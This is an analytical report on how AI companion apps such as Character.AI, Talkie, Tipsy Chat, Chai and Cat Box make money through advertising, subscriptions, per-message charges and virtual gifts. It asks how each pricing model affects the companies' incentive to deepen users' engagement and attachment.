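Several families had sued over harm to children. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle cases that included claims over the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's running record of one case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). Google had hired the app's founders in 2024. Koebler reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without them.

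The company's salaries and benefits came to about $2.5 million a month in 2026. In August, computing and staff costs alone exceeded revenue by between $3 million and $4 million. Even if computing had been free, the company would have lost at least $2 million that month.

The lawsuits probably did more damage by driving away investors, which Rijo includes among the causes of the failure. Many young technology companies survive years of losses because investors keep funding them. Character.AI had $59.4 million in cash around the time it filed, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026), enough for about seven months of losses. It needed new money because of the cost of free chat, and the legal risk was part of the reason it couldn't raise any.

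The effect of the restrictions on minors is harder to assess. From October 2025 the company limited open-ended chat for users under 18 over several months, then ended it. Reported monthly users fell from 20 million in February 2025 to 12 million in the declaration. Minors held about 2.1 million of roughly 21 million American accounts, or a tenth. If they made up the same share of active users worldwide, losing all of them would explain only about 2 million of the 8 million drop. That estimate could be far too low, since children may give a false age and may use the app more than adults do. Some adults may also have left because they disliked the age checks or the cheaper models.

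Revenue grew while Character.AI was introducing the restrictions. Advertising revenue rose fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026, and subscriptions reached their highest level. Revenue might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting, but they are less likely to have a payment card, and the company no longer had to pay for computing for those who left. The direct effect on monthly profit may therefore have been small or even positive. But the company also lost part of its audience, which weakened its case to investors. That may have mattered more, because it could cover its computing bill only by raising money.

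### The sale

Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees when it opened the bidding with an offer to license some of the company's technology, but not to buy the app. The company warned that it would shut down the platform if nobody bought it. People attached to a character faced the same danger as Replika's users in 2023, except that they could lose the whole service instead of one feature. Subscribers' billing continued unchanged in the meantime.

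In an auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by an investment fund, won the app, the brand, the models and the users' accounts. It offered $24.7 million in cash and more than $32 million in total, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million.

The winning bid is a useful measure of what the users' time was worth. It comes to about six months of revenue, or less than $3 per monthly user. Disney is paying almost two-thirds as much for a licence that brings it no users. A buyer in bankruptcy gets a discount for haste and legal risk, and this app has lost most of its staff, but the price is still very low for an audience that supposedly spends two hours a day with the product. Weak demand for paid companions is unlikely to be the reason. PYMNTS's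 *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the mobile revenue of AI companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure three years earlier.

As of 5 December, the sale still needs bankruptcy court approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The sale originally had to close by 17 December, but the company now expects to complete it around 31 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The attorneys general of 42 states have objected to transferring users' conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the initial $10 million offer came from a company formed a day earlier and put no privacy limits on the buyer. Character.AI has since said that the new owner will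 not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

The buyer will inherit an app that costs more to run than it earns, though it will not have to recover the hundreds of millions already spent. To close the gap, it can charge more people, show more advertisements, find cheaper computing or limit free chat. Only limiting free chat would give it a reason to want its heaviest free users to talk less.

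## Talkie and Xingye: character chat paid for mainly by advertisers

The Shanghai company MiniMax runs essentially one character chat app under two names, Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. In the apps' first full year, MiniMax earned most of their revenue from advertisers. Character.AI, by contrast, turned to advertisers late, when it was already losing a great deal of money on free chat.

Talkie and Xingye earned $19.5 million in 2024, three-quarters of it from advertising, according to the document MiniMax prepared for its stock market listing in Hong Kong. The company earned $30.5 million in total that year. These figures contradict some earlier press coverage, such as KrASIA's *Talkie’s global traction puts MiniMax in AI’s top tier, but risks loom*, which reported in late 2024 that Talkie relied primarily on subscriptions and purchases, and that MiniMax might earn more than $70 million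 that year.

### Revenue and users

| Talkie and Xingye | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | none | $14.6m | $9.9m | $11.2m |
| Subscriptions | $0.6m | $4.0m | $2.9m | $6.6m |
| Top-ups | $0.2m | $0.9m | $0.7m | $1.0m |
| Advertising's share | 0% | 75% | 73% | 60% |
| Average monthly users | 2.9m | 14.7m | 12.4m | 20.1m |
| Paying users | 0.12m | 0.59m | 0.49m | 1.39m |

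Top-ups are credits that users buy in advance and spend on virtual items. Talkie also sells companion "cards" by random draw, but all top-ups together made up only about 5% of revenue.

Advertising's share fell in 2025 mainly because subscriptions grew so fast. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, subscription revenue more than doubled, while advertising revenue rose by 13%. Monthly users rose by 62%, so advertising revenue per monthly user fell from about 9 cents a month to about 6. The listing document doesn't explain the fall, but MiniMax may have shown fewer advertisements or gained users in countries where advertisers pay less. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, was already talking about a pivot to Southeast Asia in spring 2024, according to KrASIA.

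Very few users pay. In the first nine months of 2025, people activated the apps on 51 million new devices, but only 1.39 million people bought anything, less than 3% of those who used the apps. These buyers spent about $5 each over the nine months, half the price of one month of Character.AI's subscription.

The same figures show that people leave quickly. About 5.7 million new devices arrived each month, yet the monthly audience stayed near 20 million. If the audience was steady, about 28% of users left each month, which by the retention formula gives an average stay of about three and a half months. That average probably combines many people who leave within days with a much smaller group who stay for a long time.

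A Talkie product manager told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in an article KrASIA translated and adapted, that among people who used the app for a week, the retention rate and the share who paid were both 80%. The paying share is hard to believe. Since 585,500 people paid in 2024, it would mean that at most about 730,000 users lasted a week, less than 1% of that year's new devices. The retention figure comes from the same person and has no stated period.

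MiniMax counts devices and accounts rather than minutes, so these figures can't be used to work out how long a typical user spends chatting. If a user chatted for five hours a month, 6 cents of advertising would come to 1.2 cents an hour. At the two hours a day that Character.AI reported for its active users, it would come to a tenth of a cent an hour.

### MiniMax's results since the listing

MiniMax has since reported combined results for all its consumer products, including Hailuo AI, a video generator that earned almost as much as Talkie and Xingye in the first nine months of 2025. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), consumer products brought in $53.1 million that year, 67% of its revenue. They brought in $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That was twice as much as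 a year earlier, but their share of revenue fell to 37% because sales to businesses and developers had grown eightfold.

MiniMax's interim accounts imply that at least $8.5 million of its consumer revenue in the first half of 2026 came from advertising and spent credits, compared with at least $9.0 million a year earlier. The company books advertising and spent credits at a single moment, but spreads subscriptions over the months they cover. The minimums assume that it also booked all sales to businesses and developers at a single moment. Advertising may therefore have stagnated while subscriptions grew, but the true total from advertising and credits in 2026 could be a good deal higher than the minimum.

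Yan told analysts in August 2026 that consumers supplied about 20% of MiniMax's annual recurring revenue (current sales projected over a year), down from about 70% a year before, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). If Talkie and Xingye were still earning at their 2025 rate, they would have supplied about a tenth of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, down from almost two-thirds in 2024. A company that gets a small share of its revenue from a companion app has less to lose by restraining it than one that depends on it, but also has less reason to tell investors much about it.

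### How an advertisement in a chat app earns money

Advertisers usually buy space in apps like Talkie through intermediaries. When a user reaches a screen with space for an advertisement, the app sends a request to a mediation platform, which offers the space to several advertising networks. The networks bid on behalf of their advertisers, and the app usually shows the highest bidder's advertisement. MiniMax records the revenue when the user views or clicks the advertisement.

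MiniMax's largest customer in 2024 was probably one such intermediary. It paid $9.4 million, more than all of the company's business customers together spent on its models and more than consumers spent on all its apps. If it bought only advertising space, it supplied nearly two-thirds of the apps' advertising revenue.

An extra hour of use is profitable when

advertisements viewed per hour × income per view > inference cost per hour

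Suppose an app earns $5 for every thousand ad views, or half a cent each. Six views an hour bring in the 3 cents assumed in the earlier worked example, while computing costs 2 cents. At three views an hour, the company loses half a cent. Clicks add income, so an hour is worth more when the user tends to tap on ads.

Income depends on the number of advertisements shown, which need not rise with the length of a conversation. HiWaifu, for example, showed a full-screen video ad at the start of each chat. At the prices above, one video covers the computing costs of 15 minutes of conversation. The company therefore earns a cent after computing costs from a user who opens six ten-minute chats, but loses a cent and a half if the user spends the same hour in one conversation.

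An app that shows advertisements this way therefore gains most from people who return often, switch between characters and browse. A large catalogue of characters suits that pattern better than a single companion. Notifications also help by bringing people back. To profit from long conversations, the company must either interrupt them with advertisements, which may drive users away, or make them cheaper to run.

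Yan said MiniMax wanted its next general model, M3.1, to cost about a third as much to run as its predecessor did at launch. If the cost of companion chat fell by the same proportion, the half-cent video would pay for 45 minutes of conversation. MiniMax cares about long conversations, and its annual report says M2-her, the model behind both apps, ranked first in a test of conversations lasting 100 turns. A character that keeps its personality for that long is a better product, but users may also find it harder to leave.

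### Whether advertising covered the cost of chat

Talkie and Xingye earned all of MiniMax's consumer revenue in the first nine months of 2024, so that period gives the best evidence of the apps' costs. MiniMax's *Financial Information*, a chapter of the listing document, reports that consumer products brought in $13.5 million and cost $16.7 million to provide. The computing needed to generate replies made up more than 90% of the company's cost of sales.

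Those costs came to about 15 cents a month for each user of the two apps. Revenue was 12 cents, including 9 cents from advertising. The true cost may have been lower, because the total may include computing for MiniMax's general assistant, which had about 2 million monthly users and no revenue. If the total covers only the two apps, advertising paid for about 59% of the cost, so an average hour of free chat lost money, as it did at Character.AI.

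Character.AI spent at least three times as much on computing per monthly user in 2026, perhaps because Talkie's users talk less or MiniMax runs cheaper models. Either would make it easier to fund the app with advertising, since ad revenue of 6 to 9 cents per user a month would cover only a small part of Character.AI's computing costs.

The margin on consumer products improved from −23.5% in the first nine months of 2024 to 4.7% in the same period of 2025, but the later figure is less informative about companion apps because half the revenue by then came from Hailuo and other products, which have quite different prices and computing costs. For Talkie and Xingye to break even in 2025, the cost of serving each user would have had to be about 30% lower than in 2024. That is plausible given the company's progress on efficiency, but it can't be confirmed from the accounts.

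In 2024 MiniMax spent $84.9 million on promotion, or 81 cents for each new user of its consumer products. Talkie and Xingye earned only 23 cents that year for each new device. Ads that bring in so little can't repay that spending unless users stay much longer than they do, which gives the company a strong reason to improve retention. It could also spend less on attracting users, and in 2025 it cut sales and distribution expenses by 40%.

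### The case against advertising

Critics regard advertising as the most dangerous way to fund a companion app, and Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, wanted it banned for these products. Part of the argument is that when ads fund the app, users never get a bill that might make them reconsider their use, while each extra visit earns the company money. A subscriber, by contrast, decides now and then whether the app is worth the fee, and a user who buys messages sees what a long night of chatting costs.

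A worry more specific to companion apps is that advertisers could pay for what a character says. People recognise a banner as an advertisement and can ignore it. But when a character they have confided in for months suggests a sleeping aid, their trust in the character extends to the suggestion, and they may not know that anyone paid for it.

Such recommendations could also earn much more than banners. Suppose a manufacturer pays $4 for each sale, the companion mentions the product once an hour, and one mention in fifty leads to a purchase. The company then earns 8 cents an hour, compared with 3 cents from six ordinary advertisements. If users who are strongly attached to their companion buy twice as often, it earns 16 cents an hour from them. Attachment raises revenue from display advertising only by bringing people back more often or for longer, but with sponsored recommendations it would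 also raise the revenue from each conversation. The company would therefore gain from deepening the attachment even if the user spent no more time in the app.

Intimate disclosures create a similar problem. Users tell companions about break-ups, debts, illnesses and sexual preferences, often when these matter most to them. Advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy, so a company that used conversations for targeting would profit from getting users to reveal more. A caring question from the character would then also serve the advertiser, and the user could not easily tell the two purposes apart. The company might not need to design such questions deliberately, because if it trained the model to increase revenue, the training could favour them.

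MiniMax's documents don't show either practice. They describe ordinary display advertisements that users view or click. The listing document says MiniMax's advertising lets the mediation platform reach users in a "contextually relevant and measurable manner". That could refer to what people say to their characters, but it could equally refer to their country, device and the type of app, which most mobile advertising uses. The objections about sponsored speech and targeting are therefore about what a company funded by advertisers would have an incentive to do next.

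### The case for it

Defenders of display advertising can argue that six cents a month per user gives the company little reason to make any one person dependent. A $9.99 subscriber brings in as much in a month as the average Talkie user would bring in from advertising in more than 13 years. If inference costs more than the advertising brings in, the company even has a reason to shorten conversations.

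Advertising also lets people use a companion without paying. More than 97% of those who used Talkie or Xingye in the first nine months of 2025 bought nothing. Teenagers, and adults on low incomes in poorer countries, would probably lose access if the apps charged everyone. Users can't run up a large bill by watching advertisements, whereas compulsive users who pay by the message or for random draws can lose a lot of money.

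This defence is more convincing about users' money than about their time. Small sums from 20 million people still add up to $11.2 million, and a change that brings everyone back once more a day increases that total at little cost. A company can choose the version of its app with the highest average number of visits without caring about any particular user. Low income per hour also makes sponsored recommendations and closer targeting more tempting, because they could turn a loss on each hour into a profit. The defence holds best for a company that shows plain advertisements, limits how many each person sees, and keeps conversations away from the system that selects the advertisements.

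### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, a general assistant, in February 2026, initially for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It placed them below the answer, labelled them as sponsored, and matched them to the subject of the conversation. They are more closely targeted than ordinary banners, though advertisers still don't pay for what the assistant itself writes.

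When OpenAI announced the test that January, it promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent and that users could turn off personalisation. It said advertising would let more people use better models without paying.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, wrote in the New York Times that people had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to ChatGPT. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules, but feared that the revenue would create strong incentives to override those rules later. Anthropic, a competitor that earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, argued that even advertisements kept separate from a chatbot's answers would give a company a reason to maximise engagement.

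OpenAI also said that it would not show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. This rule allows advertisements beside an adult's shopping queries, but a companion app that adopted it would have to keep them away from conversations about loneliness or despair, which are often the ones that attached users come back for.

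## Tipsy Chat, Zeta and Chai: paying by the message

An app that charges by the message earns money directly from the user for every reply. On Tipsy Chat, a role-play app from the Singapore company Lightspeed Intelligence, one message can cost about eight euro cents. That is more than the average Talkie user brought in from advertising in a month of 2025. Zeta, made by the South Korean company Scatter Lab, and Chai, made in Palo Alto, California, are also large character chat businesses, but there is less evidence that their income depends on the number of messages.

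### What Tipsy charges for

Tipsy Chat's users pay for messages with an in-app currency called gems. According to the app's beginner guide, the app shows an estimated price per message beside each language model. The price depends on the model and on how much of the conversation the character currently holds in memory. Pictures and videos also cost gems. Users can have the app illustrate every message automatically, but the guide warns that this uses a lot of gems.

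Tipsy Chat subscribers receive blue gems each month, and unspent ones expire at the end of the month. Red gems, which people buy in packs or earn through daily check-ins and other tasks, don't expire. In January 2026, Tipsy Chat's App Store listing in euros had plans at €5.90, €17.90, €49.90 and €99.90, and gem packs from 500 gems for €1.99 to 15,000 for €79.90. The Australian listing included a pack of 50,000 gems for A$299.

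A subscription also buys a better memory. According to Tipsy Chat's *Subscription FAQ* (2026), free users get a memory of 4,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads, while subscribers to the top plan get up to 200,000. A free user's character therefore starts forgetting fairly early in a long relationship. One App Store reviewer of Tipsy Chat complained that by level 14 the AI was contradicting the beginning of their story, so the reviewer wrote a "recap" episode to remind it.

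The levels measure how close the user is to a character. Chatting raises them, and they rise faster when the user spends more gems per message. Every five levels, the user unlocks rewards such as letters and the character's "inner thoughts". According to Tipsy's guide, the level doesn't affect the character's replies, so spending more to level up faster doesn't improve the conversation, but it lets the app present higher spending as a closer relationship.

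People who write characters for Tipsy earn 3% of the gems that others spend on those characters, paid in coins that convert into gems. Like the company, they therefore benefit when people find a character hard to stop talking to.

### A month's bill

Tipsy Chat's price per message varies. One reviewer who had reached level 8 with a character reported paying over 16 gems for each message, however short. Another reported getting 10 free gems a day, which would not cover one such message. These are two users' reports, and other models cost less, but they allow a rough calculation from the published prices.

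Suppose one user sends 20 messages a day for 30 days and another sends 100. Replika's founder said that people who wrote to their companion on a given day sent an average of 100 messages, so the second user is heavy but not extraordinary. Both pay 16 gems a message, collect their free gems and buy the cheapest combination of ordinary packs.

| | 20 messages a day | 100 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
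| Messages in the month | 600 | 3,000 |
| Gems spent | 9,600 | 48,000 |
| Free gems | 300 | 300 |
| Packs bought | One of 8,000, two of 1,000 | Six of 8,000 |
| Bill | €53.70 | €239.40 |

The calculation leaves out the €1.99 pack. It has the lowest price per gem on the list, so it is probably the special offer that Tipsy's guide describes for new users. If people could buy it repeatedly, nobody would have a reason to buy a larger pack.

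A subscription would reduce both bills, because Tipsy sells blue gems more cheaply than red ones, but subscribers might still need to buy packs. One subscriber on the standard plan wrote that she used more gems than even the highest plan provided. A cheaper model would save more. At a hypothetical price of 4 gems a message, the heavier user would need 11,700 gems after the free ones, and could buy 12,000 for €62.80.

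The bill can also rise when the user sends no more messages than before. A reviewer who titled her post "Addicted", as praise, noticed that each message cost more as a thread got longer. If the price in the example doubled to 32 gems as the history grew, the heavier user would need twelve of the 8,000-gem packs, at €478.80 a month. A long attachment to one character can therefore raise the price of each message as well as the number of months the user pays. Users can prevent some of the increase by limiting the character's memory, but the character then forgets more of what they have told it.

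### How the charge covers computing costs

The price rises because a longer history takes more computing to process, and Tipsy says it sets the number of gems for each model according to the model's computing cost. A company that charges this way avoids Character.AI's problem of free conversations that cost more than advertisers pay for them. As long as the price of a message exceeds its cost, the company profits from a user who talks all night.

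If Tipsy's prices are proportional to its costs, it also earns more from expensive messages. If half the price of every message went on computing, for example, a two-cent message would leave Tipsy one cent and an eight-cent message would leave it four. The company would therefore gain when a user switched to a more expensive model or gave the character a longer memory, even if the user sent no more messages. Tipsy's guide, however, tells users that a higher price doesn't mean a better model, and recommends a "Top Pick" for most situations.

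The cost of good models can push a company towards this kind of pricing. Storychat, another character chat app, moved its subscribers to a points system in July 2026. It told them that it wanted to offer the best models and deeper memory, which had previously been too expensive, and not to restrict their use. Its basic model remains unlimited, while premium models draw on a weekly allowance and then on points. Storychat deducts points once per message, with larger deductions for longer replies, deeper memory and more elaborate characters.

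Storychat would have lost money on flat-fee subscribers who used the best models heavily. Charging points lets it offer those models to anyone willing to pay for each reply. This benefits users, but the company also earns more when they find the conversation harder to leave.

Sacra's *Wrtn Game Economy Pricing* makes the same case to investors. Wrtn is a South Korean company whose story app sells packs of in-app currency. Sacra argues that charging for each action turns engagement directly into revenue and protects profit margins, since every message adds to costs. It compares the model to mobile story games, where the most invested players do much of the spending.

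### Zeta and Chai

Character chat can be profitable. Scatter Lab opened Zeta to the public in April 2024 and was making a profit seven months later, according to Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025). By mid-2025 the company had quarterly sales of about 5.2 billion won and an operating margin of 17%. It reported another profit and sales of 70.9 billion won for the first half of 2026, so its average quarterly sales were almost seven times those of a year earlier.

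These totals don't separate revenue from messages, subscriptions and advertisements, and the incentive depends on that division. If advertisers supplied most of the money, Zeta would be closer to Talkie than to Tipsy, though evidently with better margins. Zeta's profit is some evidence that long conversations with characters don't have to lose money, although Character.AI's accounts might suggest they do.

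Chai's growth has been similar. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $20 million at the start of 2025 to $48 million by the end of October (Chowdhry, 2025, *CHAI*). It passed $80 million at the end of March 2026, according to Chowdhry's *CHAI AI Surpasses $80 Million ARR At $2.4 Billion Estimated Valuation*, and Chai reported an annual rate of $120 million in October. All these numbers come from the company.

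Recurring revenue normally means subscriptions, which suggests that most of Chai's income doesn't rise with each message a paying user sends. Chai's website gives an annual revenue rate of $87 million and 2 million users a day. Simplify's *Chai Research*, summarising a company announcement from June 2026, puts traffic at about a billion messages a day. Those figures work out to about $3.60 a month per daily user and roughly one-fortieth of a cent per message. A 16-gem message on Tipsy costs more than 300 times as much, although Chai's average includes people who pay nothing.

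The same figures imply about 500 messages a day for each daily user, though that may include the characters' replies. Someone who sent 250 messages a day on Tipsy at 16 gems each would use 120,000 gems a month, or fifteen of the 8,000-gem packs, which would cost €598.50. Few people could pay that, so Chai users probably chat this much only because the next message is free or already paid for.

Chai still has good reasons to want heavy users. It aimed its marketing at people likely to be highly engaged and to spend a lot over their time as customers, and it has trained its models to raise the share of users who remain after 30 days. Such users are valuable to a subscription company if they keep renewing, while Tipsy can earn from them within an hour.

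### The smallest companies

Individual developers also run companion apps, often with models built by others and very little money. Four of them describe their businesses candidly in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Several had recruited users from Character.AI after it restricted minors. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter and later sold it, said its average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, while the top 1% spent three to four hours.

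If those figures are accurate, the top 1% accounted for 6% to 8% of all time spent. A company that charged everyone the same price per message would get about that share of its revenue from them if they wrote at the same speed as other users. If everyone paid a flat subscription instead, it would get 1% from them. In practice most people pay nothing, so a few users could account for a much larger share of an app's income than of the time spent on it, as happens in mobile games.

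But none of the developers told the Bureau that they charged by the message. Dennis Colley's HereHaven gives everyone unlimited free messages and charges for longer replies, more personas and simultaneous chats with one character. Noé Campo's Seewa AI allows 10 free messages a day and then sells subscriptions at $12.49 and $24.99 a month. Campo said that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible".

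A daily cap rewards the company for making users want to continue when they reach the limit, whereas per-message charging rewards it every time they continue. Each of the first ten messages costs Seewa a little and earns nothing. To send the eleventh, the user has to subscribe, ideally for the company in the middle of a conversation they don't want to leave. Once they have subscribed, further messages bring in no extra money.

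Other features of Seewa apply the same pressure. Users can choose a custom character's appearance for free, but get a payment demand when they press "create". If a user is silent for several days, an automated system emails them a message based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Campo can read users' conversations, although the site told them that what they said stayed between them and their companion.

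So far these methods have earned Seewa very little. When Campo spoke to the Bureau, the site had nearly 400 users, about 5,000 messages and roughly $100 in monthly revenue. That implies at most eight subscribers and an average of about 13 messages per user since the site opened. Most people evidently left before forming a habit. Luong, whose platform had 100,000 users, told the Bureau that every incentive in the business pushed developers towards apps that take up more of people's time.

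### When users underestimate their own use

*Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004), by DellaVigna and Malmendier, who also studied the gym contracts, offers a theory of why companies set a low price for joining and a high one for use. It considers goods that bring pleasure immediately and drawbacks later, such as gambling or credit card borrowing. Staying up late with a companion app fits this description if the user regrets it in the morning.

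In their model, the company offers a contract with an entry fee and a price per use. The customer decides whether to accept it by predicting how much they will use the product. Later, when each temptation arrives, they give the delayed cost less weight than they had planned to. For customers who don't foresee this at all, the most profitable price satisfies

price per use − cost per use = (actual use − expected use) ÷ fall in actual use for each unit of price

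If people use the product exactly as much as they expected, the company charges what each use costs and makes its profit on the entry fee. The more they underestimate their use, the more the company charges per use. Suppose a user expects to send 300 messages a month but will actually send 600, and each extra cent per message would reduce the actual number by 100. The company makes the most profit by charging three cents per message above cost.

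A hypothetical example shows why a company would prefer charging by the message to charging a flat fee. A new user expects to send 300 messages a month but sends 1,500, each of which costs half a cent to compute. A flat plan at $6 and a charge of two cents a message look equally expensive to this user at first. After $7.50 in computing costs, the company loses $1.50 on the flat plan but makes $22.50 on the message charge, which brings in $30. A competitor charging the same rate could offer $5 of free credit, cutting the expected bill to $1, and still make $17.50. In this model, competition lowers the cost of joining but not the high price per message.

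Tipsy's prices look much like this. The app is free to join, new users get bonus gems for three days, and users spend the large sums on later messages. But the theory depends on users misjudging their future behaviour, and the prices alone can't prove that they do. The theory describes new users better than old ones, because someone who has bought six packs a month since spring knows roughly what the app costs them.

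Users may also misjudge the price, which can happen even to someone with perfect self-control. According to the *FAQ* for Yumina, an interactive story platform, people who run out of credits unexpectedly have almost always chosen a premium model or set the memory far above the default.

### Free messages and habits

A second theory applies even if users make no mistakes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994), Becker, Grossman and Murphy treat a good as addictive if consuming more now makes people want more later. A seller with some control over its price then has a reason to charge less today than it otherwise would, because today's sales increase later demand. It may even sell at a loss at first.

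A companion app that gives each user ten free messages a day, at a cost of half a cent each, would spend $1.50 per user per month. If some users then become regular customers for three months, each bringing in $22.50 a month after computing costs, the company recovers the cost of the free month once 2.2% of users do so. The company needs users to form a habit of using its own app, because a user who has learned to enjoy companions in general can switch to a competitor. A character that remembers months of conversation makes switching less likely.

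The theory fits Tipsy's bonuses for new users, which end after a few days, as an introductory price should. When Storychat switched to points, it gave subscribers 10,000 to try the premium models, which could accustom them to replies they would later have to pay for. The theory fits a permanent daily allowance less well because the price of those first messages never rises. The allowance may work more as a way to charge heavy users while letting light users chat for free, and it gives everyone a reason to return each day.

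Free messages also let people try a companion before paying, so a company would probably offer some even if its product formed no habits. A few evenings would be enough for a trial. An allowance that renews every day for years is stronger evidence that free messages are meant to build a habit, although it also lets people who can't pay keep using the app.

### Price as a brake

Charging by the message has one clear advantage for users who want to limit themselves, since carrying on costs money. A person with an unlimited subscription can talk until morning without paying extra, while on Tipsy another hundred messages at 16 gems would cost about €8. Some users respond to this. One reviewer said they couldn't afford to pay "fifty quid a month for an ai buddy", and another described choosing cheaper models and shorter memories for some stories to save gems for others.

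Evidence from cigarettes suggests that prices affect even addictive consumption. Becker, Grossman and Murphy estimated that a permanent 10% price rise reduced smoking by about 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's model, people who know they lack self-control prefer a high price per use and a low entry fee, because the price helps them stop. The same pricing can therefore help these users while exploiting those who overestimate their self-control.

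But a per-message price discourages use only if users notice it when they decide whether to continue. Gems make that harder, because a user has to remember the price of the pack to work out that a 16-gem message costs eight cents. Users also pay for gems before the conversation begins, so sending a message reduces their balance in the app, not their bank balance. They don't face another painful decision about spending money until the gems run out, perhaps 500 messages later.

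Monthly allowances can make additional messages free. Suppose a subscriber has 1,600 blue gems left on the last day of the month. The gems expire overnight, so sending a hundred more messages costs nothing extra, and stopping would feel like waste. Plans with daily limits have a similar effect. Tolan's *What are the subscription options?* describes one plan with about 100 messages a day, another with about 300, and a third with no limit. Price doesn't discourage a user from sending messages within the limit, and on the unlimited plan it never does. A user who keeps reaching a limit can upgrade once instead of deciding every evening whether to pay for more messages.

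Price can also change the quality of a conversation without shortening it. Storychat shows the estimated charge before the user sends a message, but when the premium allowance runs out, the user can continue with the free model. According to Storychat's guide *Choosing an AI Model*, that model may slow down under heavy use, but it never cuts the conversation off. This arrangement helps users who want to spend less but does little for those who want to talk less.

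Two reviewers of Tipsy asked the company to let them earn messages by watching advertisements, as other apps do. This would spare people short of money from large bills, but it would also let them keep chatting when the price might have stopped them. Tipsy could easily make the price a stronger deterrent by showing the month's total in euros in the history it already keeps of every gem a user earns or spends.

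## Linky, Cat Box and Enjoy: virtual currency, gifts and random draws

Tipsy Chat users spend gems mainly on replies, which cost the company money to generate. Cat Box, Enjoy and Linky also sell extras such as story chapters, gifts for a character and randomly drawn cards. A gift costs the company almost nothing to supply, whatever its price. Profit therefore depends less on how long people talk than on how much they want to please a character or find out what happens next.

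### Cat Box: story chapters for less than one yuan

ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, launched Cat Box (猫箱) in China in March 2024. Users invent characters or choose existing ones, and the characters keep diaries, post on a social feed and turn their conversations with the user into novels. One yuan (roughly 15 US cents) buys 100 units of a currency called cat food, and a chapter of a novel costs less than one yuan, according to *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅. Users can also spend cat food on a character's posts and other exclusive content, according to the same site's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026).

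Cat Box also offers a membership at 25 yuan a month. According to the app's store description, as copied by Mergeek, members get smarter characters, longer voice calls and no slowdown at busy times. But 虎嗅 reports that one-yuan top-ups bring in more than memberships do. People may hesitate to commit to 25 yuan a month, whereas one more yuan is easy to spend in the middle of a good scene, and the same choice comes up again in the next chapter. One person who had used the app for almost two years had spent nearly 1,000 yuan in the past three months. That equals about eleven one-yuan top-ups a day, or about thirteen times the price of membership over the same period.

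Sensor Tower estimates that Cat Box earned more than $22 million from purchases on Apple devices in the 31 months from its launch to October 2026, or about $700,000 a month. The app had between 1 and 2 million monthly users for most of that time, so it earned roughly 35 to 70 cents per user per month, not counting Android purchases and advertising. Talkie and Xingye earned about 10 cents per user per month from all sources in the first nine months of 2025.

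Cat Box seems to have earned about as much per user as Character.AI, although its users spent perhaps an eighth as much time on the app. Character.AI earned 44 cents per monthly user in August 2026, when its chief executive put average use at two hours a day. Cat Box's users averaged 14.8 minutes a day in July, according to data from the research firm Analysys cited by 虎嗅. The comparison is uncertain because the two companies' users may have been counted differently and Sensor Tower's revenue figure is an estimate.

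Cat Box's revenue rose in 2025 while its monthly audience fell. 虎嗅 gives two reasons. The app showed more advertisements and charged for more features after an initial free period, and the users who stayed had put so much time and money into their characters that they found it hard to leave. The first reason could explain the whole rise, since higher charges drive away casual users and raise what the others pay. The second is the reporters' interpretation, though it fits what some users told them. Other users left, complaining that the app had got worse.

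### Enjoy: gifts that raise an intimacy level

Enjoy – AI Town is closer to a life simulation game. Users create a version of themselves, such as a tramp who hopes to become a billionaire, and meet characters in homes and elsewhere in a town. According to 虎嗅's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), users can hug or kiss a character, visit its home or raise a child with it, but the more advanced interactions require higher intimacy levels. Users raise the level by chatting with the character, feeding it and giving it presents.

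The app has two main currencies. Coins buy food, gifts and items that other users have made. Hearts pay for new story chapters and certain central interactions. Users can earn coins by completing tasks, inviting friends or playing a built-in puzzle game, but they get free hearts only when their account reaches a new level, and then only a few. The app also offers three subscriptions, which speed up the relationship's progress.

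Users can raise the intimacy level by chatting or by buying gifts. The company has a reason to prefer gifts, because they bring in revenue at almost no cost, while chatting adds to its computing bill.

In August 2026 Enjoy changed the rewards in its puzzle game. Some players said they had earned 500 to 800 coins a day before the change, and could no longer save up enough even after playing for a long time. Enjoy Global, the company behind the app, sells 600 silver coins for $8.99 on the App Store. If those are the same coins, the players had been earning $7.50 to $12 worth a day. Few of them would have spent over $200 a month on coins, so the company wasn't losing that much revenue, but players who could earn coins for free clearly had less reason to buy them.

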